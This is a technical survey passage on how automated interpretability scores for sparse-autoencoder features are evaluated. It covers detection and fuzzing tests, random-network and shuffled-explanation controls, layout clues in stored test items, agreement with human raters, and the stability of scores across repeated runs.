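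Tests with only hard negatives can also be too severe. Suppose only nine silent passages in the million contained "stop", instead of 900. "The word stop" would then have a precision of 0.92 and be a decent explanation, but it would still score 0.5 on a test whose negatives all contained "stop". A score on hard negatives measures whether an explanation can separate passages that activate the unit from similar passages that don't, but not how common those similar passages are, so it makes sense to report a score on random negatives too.

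Constructed negatives must also be free of clues unrelated to the explanation. On stored test items for 500 features, Chen found that a rule that ignored the explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the items.

### One label shared by many features

An explanation can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted repeated labels among 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, across 18 layers of the two models. Some of these features had notes with details that the label left out, such as that the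 feature activated in algebra or in scientific text.

McCann points out that detection scoring can't reveal this. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score, even if the label fits one better than the other. McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure that difference. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the scorer sees one passage where only f fires and one where only g fires, and rates how well each fits f's explanation. The score is the share of pairs in which f's passage gets the higher rating, averaged over several choices of g. If the explanation were "the word stop" and g were the bus-stop feature, the score would be about 0.5.

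McCann estimates that using eight similar features and four pairs for each would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not run the method, so its effect on real explanations is unknown. A version that needs less compute divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. This penalty seems too blunt, because features in different layers may well respond to the same thing, in which case a shared label is correct. It also applies only to labels with identical wording, so the long sentences that explainers write would almost always avoid it, even when they mean the same thing. The labels in McCann's data average three words. McCann expects automated labels to repeat at least as often, but does not test this.

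### Text written from the explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation by having a model write text that fits it and then checking whether the unit activates on that text. According to Paulo and colleagues, Singh and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023. In EleutherAI's version, the model writes ten passages that should activate the feature, and the test counts how many do.

Asking a model to write sentences that fit an explanation, then checking whether they activate the feature, catches many broad explanations. Suppose a feature activates on "don't stop" but its explanation is just the word "stop". A model asked for ten sentences with that word would also write about buses, rain and traffic, and most of its sentences would not activate the feature. EleutherAI ran the test on about 300 explanations of GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction did not produce sentences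 that activated the feature. Either the explanations left out essential context or the model that wrote the sentences wasn't good enough, and the test doesn't show which.

Testing an explanation on sentences that a model writes from it does not catch explanations that are too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation mentions only "don't". If a model wrote ten sentences from that explanation, the feature would fire on all ten, just as it would with the complete explanation. A test that compares average activation might even favour the narrow explanation, if the feature fired more strongly after "don't" than after "won't". The result also depends on which sentences the model tends to write. EleutherAI notes that a model given a broad explanation might happen to write only sentences with "don't", in which case the test would not show that the explanation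 is too broad or that the feature also fires after "won't".

*CoSy* (2024), by Kopf and colleagues, applies the idea to neurons in image models. It uses an image generator to make pictures of the concept named in the explanation, then compares the neuron's activation on these with its activation on ordinary photographs. Its two scores are an AUROC, which measures how well the neuron's activation separates the two sets, and the difference between the average activations.

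Oikarinen and colleagues tested both kinds of metric, and both failed the missing labels test. The separation measure detected that half the labels were missing on 53 percent of real units, and the difference in averages did so on 60 percent, although both detected extra labels at least 99 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the failure to counting only the generated inputs as containing the concept, which always leaves the labels incomplete. The evaluation also leaves out natural inputs that activate the unit for some other reason. They advise against relying on generated inputs alone.

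*LINE* (2026), a system that explains image neurons by proposing and revising labels, uses *CoSy* as a benchmark, with control photographs from ImageNet or Places365. Like *CoSy*, *LINE* generates images of concepts, so the benchmark tests labels in much the same way as the system finds them, and labels that are too narrow could pass both.

### Keeping the measures separate

Detection with random negatives favours broad explanations and tests on generated text favour narrow ones, so an explanation that does well on both is less likely to be too broad or too narrow. *FADE* (2025), a framework by Puri and colleagues, measures clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Together these cover how the feature reacts to instances of the described concept, the quality of the description, and the feature's causal role in the model's output.

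Puri and colleagues compared several types of feature, layers and ways of writing descriptions, and concluded that methods relying on one metric, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. They also found that larger explainers and more examples in the prompt improved the descriptions. Using several measures helps identify what to fix. A single score of 0.75 could belong to an explanation that misses half the activating passages or to one that accepts half the non-activating ones. The first needs to be broader and the second narrower.

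*From Input to Output* avoids this ambiguity by setting separate 80 percent minimums for covering activations and for rejecting near misses. The explanation "the word stop" would easily pass the first, but it would fail the second if the near misses included sentences about bus stops.

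## Controls with random networks, shuffled explanations and rules that never read the explanation

A detection score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without control experiments, which show what the same test gives when there is nothing to explain or when the scorer has the wrong explanation. Scores stay high when the subject model has random instead of trained weights, and on some test items a simple rule that ignores the explanation does better than the language models that use it. But scores fall almost to chance when the scorer gets a different feature's explanation, so the explanations do contribute something.

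### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A method for finding out what a model learned in training ought to give a different result on a model that had no training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in a study that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this holds for SAEs. They used the Pythia models, an open family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

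- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
- **Step 0.** The model's original random weights from before training, which Pythia's developers published.
- **Randomized, including embeddings.** Every weight matrix holds random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces.
- **Randomized, excluding embeddings.** The same, except that the model keeps its trained tables for turning tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions.
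- **Noise control.** The trained model, which receives a fresh random vector for each token in place of the token's own vector. The word "cat" then has a different vector every time it appears, so the activations have no consistent relation to the text, and explanations should score at chance.

The researchers trained SAEs on the vectors passed between layers, using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active features per token. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing, measured by AUROC.

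The scores for the trained and randomized models were close together, and the noise control scored far below both. The same was true of detection scores. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smaller models, and scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million did not change the pattern.

As a robustness check, Heap and colleagues also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many features as the activation vector has entries, compared with the study's usual 64 times, and only four features active at once. These SAEs rebuilt the activations much less accurately, yet their features had similar fuzzing scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes parts of the SAE and reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines, compared with 0.90 for fully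 trained SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the random-network comparison on Pythia-1B with their own benchmark. The trained model's features again had only slightly higher automated interpretability scores, but they did much better on sparse probing, in which a simple classifier uses a few features to detect a property of the text. Some of that gap comes from the network rather than the SAE, because classifiers do worse on a random network's activations even without an SAE.

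Anthropic had run the experiment in 2023 on the one-layer model from *Towards monosemanticity* and reached the opposite conclusion. The SAE trained on the random version of that model produced many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find explanations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone have.

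The two studies used very different networks and different judges. Anthropic's researchers inspected the features and tried to interpret them, whereas Heap and colleagues compared average scores from a language model. Anthropic's automated scores separated the trained and random networks less clearly than its researchers' inspection did. The two studies' results are compatible if a random network yields mostly single-token features, since those are the easiest for a language model to explain and score.

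### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Take the passages that activate a feature most strongly, add up the activation that falls on each distinct token v, and divide by the total to get a share p(v). The token entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

A feature that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split equally between four tokens has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The values the paper reports for single features seem to be rescaled, since none exceeds 0.74.

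Entropy does separate the versions. It is high at every layer in the noise control. In the trained model it rises with depth, as one would expect if later layers respond to ideas broader than particular words. In the randomized models it is usually lower than in the other two and does not rise with depth.

The paper prints scores and entropies for randomly sampled features of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Averaging them gives the figures below.

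| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean entropy | Mean fuzzing AUROC | Mean AUROC, last four of the eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Randomized, including embeddings | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Sixteen features per row is too few to take a difference of 0.02 seriously. In the later layers, though, the random networks score about 0.1 higher, and the trained model's entropy is 0.52, compared with 0.14 in the earlier layers. The trained model probably scores lower because its later features are harder to put into words. If so, choosing between networks by average score would penalize the one with the more interesting features.

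The trained model has some features with both high entropy and high scores. The randomized networks have few, and their scores tend to fall as entropy rises. For example, one feature from a random network fires on the ampersand, has zero entropy and scores a perfect 1.00. A trained feature from layer 20 fires on the first part of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, and scores 0.90 with an entropy of 0.64.

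Entropy is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The noise control has the highest entropy, although its features are meaningless. A feature that fired on "bank" only in passages about rivers would have zero entropy, although detecting it depends on the context as well as the token. Entropy is informative only alongside a score, and high values of both suggest a pattern that goes beyond particular words.

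### Whether the scores on random networks are wrong

One reply to Heap and colleagues is that a random network may have interpretable features, in which case the high scores are correct. A random network still gives each token a fixed vector and passes it through fixed matrices, so later layers retain much of the information about which token came in. If an SAE finds a direction that is active on "vegetables" and the explainer describes it that way, the explanation is true and its score of 0.96 is justified.

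The paper's toy models support this. Suppose that an input vector x is a mixture of a few active properties, x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of D are the properties' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

If the input is Dz, where z is a sparse list, a random linear layer W outputs WDz. The output is generated by the same z, so an SAE can be used to look for the same properties there. A random layer with a nonlinearity may also add sparsity. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs about as sparsely when the inputs were noise as when they had sparse structure. The researchers do not settle whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of text or mostly add their own.

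The reply supports using the score to measure whether a feature's activations are easy to describe. It does not support using the score as evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned, which is how many SAE papers use it. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find anything beyond what random networks contain, but they don't claim that these SAEs find nothing more. They want random-network baselines to become routine.

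Some of the high scores in random networks look undeserved, however. In its printed passages, one feature fires on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in French words such as "découvrir", yet its explanation is "Polite expressions of gratitude", which scores 0.946. Another feature fires on words like "undaunted" and "haunted", but its explanation is about the token "ol" and scores 0.926. The explainer may have seen different passages from the printed ones, which would account for the mismatch. A scorer could also do well on fuzzing items for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

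### How fuzzing items give away their answers

Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it depends only on how a test item was built: the position of each token, which tokens are marked, and which passage each token belongs to. Such a rule uses neither the explanation nor the words of the passage. If it scores well, the way the items were built provides clues to the answers.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small contain two clues. Chen sampled 500 features at random, which had 1,001 stored scoring runs in total, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each test has 20 activating and five non-activating passages, compared with 200 passages in the version described earlier.

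The first clue is a token's position, because Neuronpedia crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. That activation falls on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of these passages. The marks in an activating passage cover every token with at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum activation, so they nearly always include the ninth.

The second clue is in the marks in the non-activating passages. The code resets its random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land on the same positions in every non-activating passage, and those positions almost never include the ninth. The code also adds too many marks, because it sets their number from the average count of all active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 0.3 threshold. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9.

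A rule can therefore accept an item whenever the ninth token has a mark, or whenever the number of marks differs from the number in the non-activating passages. The table compares such rules with the language models' scores on the same items. The lower rows are for items that Chen built with EleutherAI's delphi library. Those items have no stored scores.

| Test items | What the rule uses | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
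|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | mark on the centre token | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| The same | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings, 50 features | no mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | none |
| The same | number of marks | 0.944 | none |

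The newer Gemma tests use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, which removes the position clue but not the count. Delphi's default passages are not centred on the peak either, but its code always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a non-activating passage. Only 4.3 percent of activating passages have a mark there, so rejecting every passage with a mark on the 25th token gives a balanced accuracy of (0.957 + 1)/2, or 0.978.

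The same arithmetic gives a general limit. Let D be the largest difference that any property of the marks shows between the two kinds of item, here 1 − 0.043. No rule that uses only the marks can exceed

balanced accuracy = ½(1 + D)

When the marks follow the same distribution in activating and non-activating passages, D is 0 and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. One possible fix is therefore to give each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage for the same feature. Chen derived this but did not build or test it.

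The delphi build also drew the explainer's passages and the test passages with the same seed, so the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. This undermined the test, which is meant to use new text, but the other 40 examples were unaffected.

Neuronpedia's stored test runs keep the passages and the verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks and guess which version of the code had produced them. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in the non-activating passages. If those positions were completely random, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, about half. The counting rule does not depend on positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

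### Sequence order and the two parts of a correlation

Cropping also affects simulation. A predictor that puts 1 on the ninth token of every stored GPT-2 passage and 0 elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations, which is far above most published simulation scores. Chen gives a formula for the case in which a feature fires only on centre tokens. If centre tokens are a share π of all tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of the activation on those tokens divided by its mean, then

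r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Suppose a feature fired equally strongly on the ninth token of all 20 activating passages and nowhere else. Then π would be 1/17, κ would be 0.5 because of the five silent passages, and the score would be 0.89. Real features sometimes fire on neighbouring tokens and at uneven strength, which lowers the score.

The passages in OpenAI's simulation data are not centred, but their order is a clue because the five strongest come first. Chen scored a rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five passages and 0 on the rest. It averaged 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and beat the simulator on 287 of them. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

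A rule like this can't tell one token from another within a passage, and it scores anyway because the correlation rewards two separate abilities. Write each activation as its passage's average plus a deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero within each passage, so the products of deviations and averages cancel, and the correlation divides into two terms:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

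Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted deviations within passages, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that gives every token in a passage the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first term is zero and the score cannot exceed η.

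The passage in the timetable example has activations 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0. If we add a second passage of six tokens on which the unit is silent, the total squared deviation is 59.67, of which 8.33 comes from the difference between the passages, so η is √(8.33/59.67), or 0.37. Predictions based only on knowing that the first passage is the active one would therefore score 0.37, with no information about Toronto. The explanation "Toronto" scores 0.97 on the two passages, of which 0.86 comes from within them and 0.11 from between them.

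For OpenAI's 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, the score a simulator would get if it knew each passage's true average activation but nothing about its tokens. GPT-4's simulator scores 0.160 overall, well below that. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, and its r_w of 0.143 shows that it locates active tokens to some extent. But a simulator that only recognized which passages were on the right topic could get the same overall score. Reporting r_w next to r would distinguish the two cases without extra requests to the scorer.

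### Shuffled explanations

In a shuffled control, the scorer gets the same test passages with another unit's explanation. Its performance should fall to chance if it relies on the explanation, but would drop little if it relies on clues in the passages.

To run this control without the position clue, Chen computed new activations for 49 of the GPT-2 features on ordinary web text. Each feature has about ten 64-token passages, five cut so that the peak activation falls at a random position and five chosen at random. The rule that predicts activity on the centre token now scores 0.003. A rule that predicts activity at the best single position for all features, picked with hindsight, scores 0.015.

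An earlier attempt to remove the position clue joined stored passages in groups of four, but position within each piece still indicated where the activity was. A rule that predicted activity at the centre of each piece scored 0.496, compared with 0.476 for Jev, the commercial decision model from Chen's comparison of simulators.

Recomputing activations also requires including the special token that language models usually place at the start of a text. Leaving it out produced activations that had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values, and including it raised the median to 0.978. The model gives whatever comes first a vector about 29 times the usual length. If the special token is missing, the first real word gets that vector, and the SAE puts most of its activity on that word.

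| Scorer | Test | Correct explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | simulation, 49 features, new passages | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the same | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev | detection, 50 features (balanced accuracy) | 0.803 | 0.504 |

Both scorers clearly use the explanation. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 comes from within passages, so Jev is mostly finding the right tokens. Llama's result is weaker. It beats its shuffled control on 41 of the 49 features, but does no better than a predictor that always picks the same position for a given feature, chosen by looking at the true activations. That predictor averages 0.171, and Llama beats it on 25 features.

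Shuffling the explanations can also expose a scorer that doesn't work. Two open decision models that Chen tried on the GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.012 and 0.000, and neither score was distinguishable from what the same model got with shuffled explanations.

The test is still easy to pass, because the shuffled explanation usually describes something unrelated, and even a much too broad explanation will score higher. For example, "the word stop" would score higher than an explanation about French surnames on the feature that fires after "don't" and "won't". The "vegetables" feature from the random network would also pass, so this control can't replace a random-network baseline.

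### Whether the shortcuts change any conclusions

Language models do not necessarily follow a rule just because it scores well without the explanation. Among the first 50 features, Chen found only 16 stored fuzzing items for each of three scorers on which the centre clue and the correct answer disagreed. Eleven were activating passages with no mark in the centre, and the scorers accepted nine or ten of them. Five were non-activating passages with a mark in the centre, and the scorers rejected all of them. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the models use the position of the marks.

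It is less clear whether the scorers use the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may notice the extra marks, or features with few active tokens may just be easier to judge. Heap and colleagues' noise control is somewhat reassuring. Its features scored at chance in fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B, which would be unlikely if the scorer had been getting its answers from the layout of the items.

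A small scorer trained on such data, however, can do well without the explanation. Chen trained the sentence encoder described earlier on Neuronpedia's cropped passages, and a version trained without explanations reached 83 percent of its score. On the new passages with randomly placed peaks, the encoder trained with explanations dropped from 0.526 to 0.193. Anyone who trains a simulator to replace a large model and save compute, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama's neurons, has reason to run the same check.

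The clues matter most for published results if they change which features score highest. Chen designed a test for this in advance, using Jev's simulation scores for the 49 features on both sets of passages. The scores on the cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores of the centre-token rule, so they partly reflect how the passages were cut. But they had a higher rank correlation, 0.73, with the scores on the new passages. By the criterion set in advance, the test did not show that cropping reorders the features.

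Jev's average score was 0.478 on the cropped passages and 0.331 on the new ones, and it scored lower on the new ones for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of silent passages, so the clue may not be responsible for the whole drop.

The evidence on rankings is limited to one SAE on one small model and one commercial scorer whose design and training data are not public. When Chen ran the same test on synthetic rankings, it detected harm only once the cropping effect made up about 60 percent of the mixture, so it would have missed a milder reordering of the features.

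## Agreement between scores, with human raters and across repeated runs

There is only partial evidence that simulation, detection and fuzzing rank explanations in a similar order, agree with human raters, and give similar results on a second run, as they should if they all measure how good an explanation is.

### Correlations between scores on the same explanations

Paulo and colleagues used five tests to score the same 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each test used the usual 200 passages. The table gives Spearman (rank) correlations.

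| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, and their scores agree well. Detection, embedding and surprisal all judge whole passages, and their scores also agree fairly well. Agreement between the two groups is weaker, except for the correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection. Simulation and detection correlate at 0.44, so the ranking from one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking from the other. Selecting the best explanations by simulation score would therefore give a rather different set than selecting them by detection score.

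In the table, simulation has the lowest average correlation with the other four scores (0.41, against 0.47 for surprisal), which doesn't quite match Paulo and colleagues' remark that surprisal agrees least with the others.

A weak simulator causes some of this disagreement. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. These increases are small, so most of the gap between simulation and detection probably comes from the difference between locating the tokens that activate a feature and recognising the passages that contain them.

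### Agreement with human raters

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well an explanation fitted a passage, using four options from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The raters judged 700 passages for 81 explanations, at least five per explanation, and an explanation's human score was its average rating.

| Test | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
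|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, each of the higher correlations is uncertain by at least 0.1 either way, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance. The gap between those three and the other two is too large to be chance.

The rating scale may have helped fuzzing, since the scale's top option is about tokens, which fuzzing tests directly and detection doesn't test at all. The wording also suggests that raters saw mostly activating passages. If so, they could have given top marks to an explanation that was much too broad, and a score that also failed to penalise broad explanations would have agreed with them more closely. High agreement with people is therefore good evidence that a score is high for explanations that fit, but weaker evidence that it is low for explanations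 that are too broad.

Results for image models are similarly mixed. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studied SAEs for vision models and found that the standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with a score based on written explanations. In a user study, the explanation-based score did capture the quality people perceived.

### Rerunning the pipeline

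None of these correlations show whether a feature would get the same score twice. Van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026) tested this on SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They tried to score about 250 features in each experiment, with Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
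- **Draw.** Five times, they picked ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest and wrote a new explanation.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

They also compared three SAE designs with everything else fixed. Their four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the described concept.

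Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between features with the differences between repeated scores of the same feature:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose that scores differ across features with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that rerunning the pipeline moves each feature's score with the same standard deviation. The ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. If the standard deviation across features were only 0.05 and the noise stayed the same, the ICC would fall to 0.2. So a low ICC can mean that the scores are noisy or that the features all score about the same. By convention, values below 0.5 count as poor and values above 0.75 as good.

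| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, as it should be for a test of meaning. Changing the passages affects every score badly. Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall, mainly because a change of explainer affects it least. They call fuzzing unreliable under every change, although its scores agree better across draws than those of the other three.

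Simulation scores can vary between draws even when the explanation stays the same. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same printed explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time. Two runs that give similar explanations may therefore give different scores.

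Detection's poor ICC across draws has a partial remedy in longer tests. Averaging m independent runs raises the reliability to

m · ICC / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

Van der Ben and colleagues used only ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature. Averaging ten such runs would use as many passages as one of Paulo and colleagues' tests, and would raise detection's reliability from 0.18 to about 0.68 on Pythia-160M and from 0.07 to about 0.43 on Apertus-8B.

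### Steady averages and changing rankings

Averages can hide this instability. Mean detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia-160M, so a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that the test was very repeatable.

To compare rankings, van der Ben and colleagues took the k highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divided this ratio by its expected value under random selection, k/(2N − k) for N features, to get the lift. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than expected by chance.

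When the explanations were reworded, the top ten features by detection score on Pythia-160M had a lift of 43, equivalent to nine of the ten appearing on both lists. With new draws, the lift was 2.1, or fewer than one shared feature on average. On Apertus-8B, the lift across draws was 0.99. Anyone who picks the ten best features from one run, to study them closely or to steer the model, would probably get almost entirely different features from the next run.

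Detection's rankings are unstable partly because a test of only 20 passages gives coarse scores. Many features must therefore tie near the top, and the tie-breaking rule helps decide which ones make the list. This may be why the top-ten lists from Gemini Flash's and GPT-4o mini's explanations had only one feature in common, although the two models' explanations gave an ICC of 0.75 for detection on Pythia-160M.

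The averages also sometimes vary between draws. Mean simulation scores over the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. The two models share no features, yet the same draws scored high and low in both, and purity shows a similar pattern. Independent noise in each feature would not cause this, so something attached to each draw, such as the random seed that selects and orders the passages, probably shifted all the scores together. The near-zero ICC for simulation may therefore be due as much to this particular set-up as to simulation in general.

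The study's version of simulation also seems to differ from OpenAI's. The paper describes a correlation over tokens, but its printed prompt has the scorer give one number per passage. If the code follows the prompt, the test is closer to graded detection, which might also explain why its scores of 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora are much higher than those in most other surveys.

### Pipeline choices against SAE design

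Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE. In their breakdown for simulation on Pythia-160M, draws account for 50 percent, corpora for 38 percent and SAE design for 2 percent. Design accounts for 3 percent or less in every other case except detection on Apertus-8B, where it reaches 15 percent. (The paper's text gives somewhat different figures from its table, such as 59 percent for draws.)

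The comparison is a little lopsided because it sets four pipeline choices against one design choice. The shares also add up to about 100 percent with none assigned to differences between features, so they show where the instability comes from but not how large it is. Because two SAEs have no matching features, a difference in design can appear only as a shift in the overall distribution of scores.

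Despite these objections, the choice of score can change which SAE design looks better. On Pythia-160M, the standard SAE scored higher than a Matryoshka SAE (a design that nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones) on simulation, 0.76 to 0.60, but slightly lower on detection, 0.66 to 0.68. A paper that reported one score from one draw could therefore have favored either design. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* says that statistically significant differences between SAE designs are hard to find with automated scores, and quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that most variants perform comparably. The designs may be about equally interpretable, or the scores may be too noisy to separate them.

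Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation over several draws before comparing SAEs. They suggest treating scores with an ICC below 0.5, or a top-k lift below 2, as too unstable to compare between papers. Their evidence comes from one scorer and one layer of each model, and they don't claim that it generalises further.

### Why fuzzing does well in one study and badly in the other

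Fuzzing scores agreed best with human raters in Paulo and colleagues' study and were the least consistent across repeated runs in van der Ben and colleagues' study. The two groups gave the scorer nearly the same instructions but built different tests.

| | Paulo and colleagues | Van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly marked items | passages that do not activate the feature | apparently activating passages with the wrong tokens marked |
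| Activating passages | 100, from the whole activation range | 10, from the strongest |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini Flash |
| Typical fuzzing score | median 0.76 | mean 0.51 to 0.57 |
| What the study measured | agreement with people | agreement between runs |

The first row probably matters most, since Llama 3 70B accepted nearly all the wrongly marked activating passages in EleutherAI's original test. A scorer that accepted all ten correctly marked passages and nine of ten wrongly marked ones would score 0.55, about what van der Ben and colleagues report. Their fuzzing scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04 across features in the draw experiment, so one changed answer moves a feature's score by roughly a standard deviation. The ICC is bound to be low when features differ so little.

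Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores are much more spread out, with the middle half between 0.67 and 0.86, and are based on ten times as many passages. They must also be more repeatable, because a noisy score can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. A correlation of 0.69 with human ratings therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.48, even if the ratings were perfect. Van der Ben and colleagues' ICC of 0.35 across draws would limit the correlation to 0.59, and their ICC of 0.16 on Apertus-8B would limit it to 0.40.

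The two results are compatible. Van der Ben and colleagues' advice not to rely on fuzzing alone is sound for short tests with hard wrong items. The longer test with easier items agrees well with people, but its items are easier partly because of clues unrelated to the explanation, and Paulo and colleagues didn't measure its stability directly by repeating it on new passages.

### When a different corpus should change the score

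A feature's score should stay the same if only the random draw changes, but a change of corpus can justify a different score. A feature that responds to programming terms may have a clear meaning in GitHub code but hardly any activity on Wikipedia, where a low score would be correct. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't explain the instability between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text.

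That argument is weakened by the makeup of the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets and is more varied than ordinary web pages. The stronger evidence is that changing the corpus reduced agreement only slightly more than redrawing passages from a single corpus. On Pythia-160M, the ICC for detection was 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across draws, so most of the change between corpora could be noise from sampling passages. Separating the effect of the corpus from this noise would take several draws within each corpus. A feature is specific to a corpus if its scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus.

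Scores can also be stable across corpora when the explanations are incomplete. One Pythia feature got simulation scores between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four corpora. Its explanation from the Pile was about bacterial species and infection, while its explanation from GitHub code was about computer viruses. Each explanation fitted its own corpus, but neither covered the feature's whole range.

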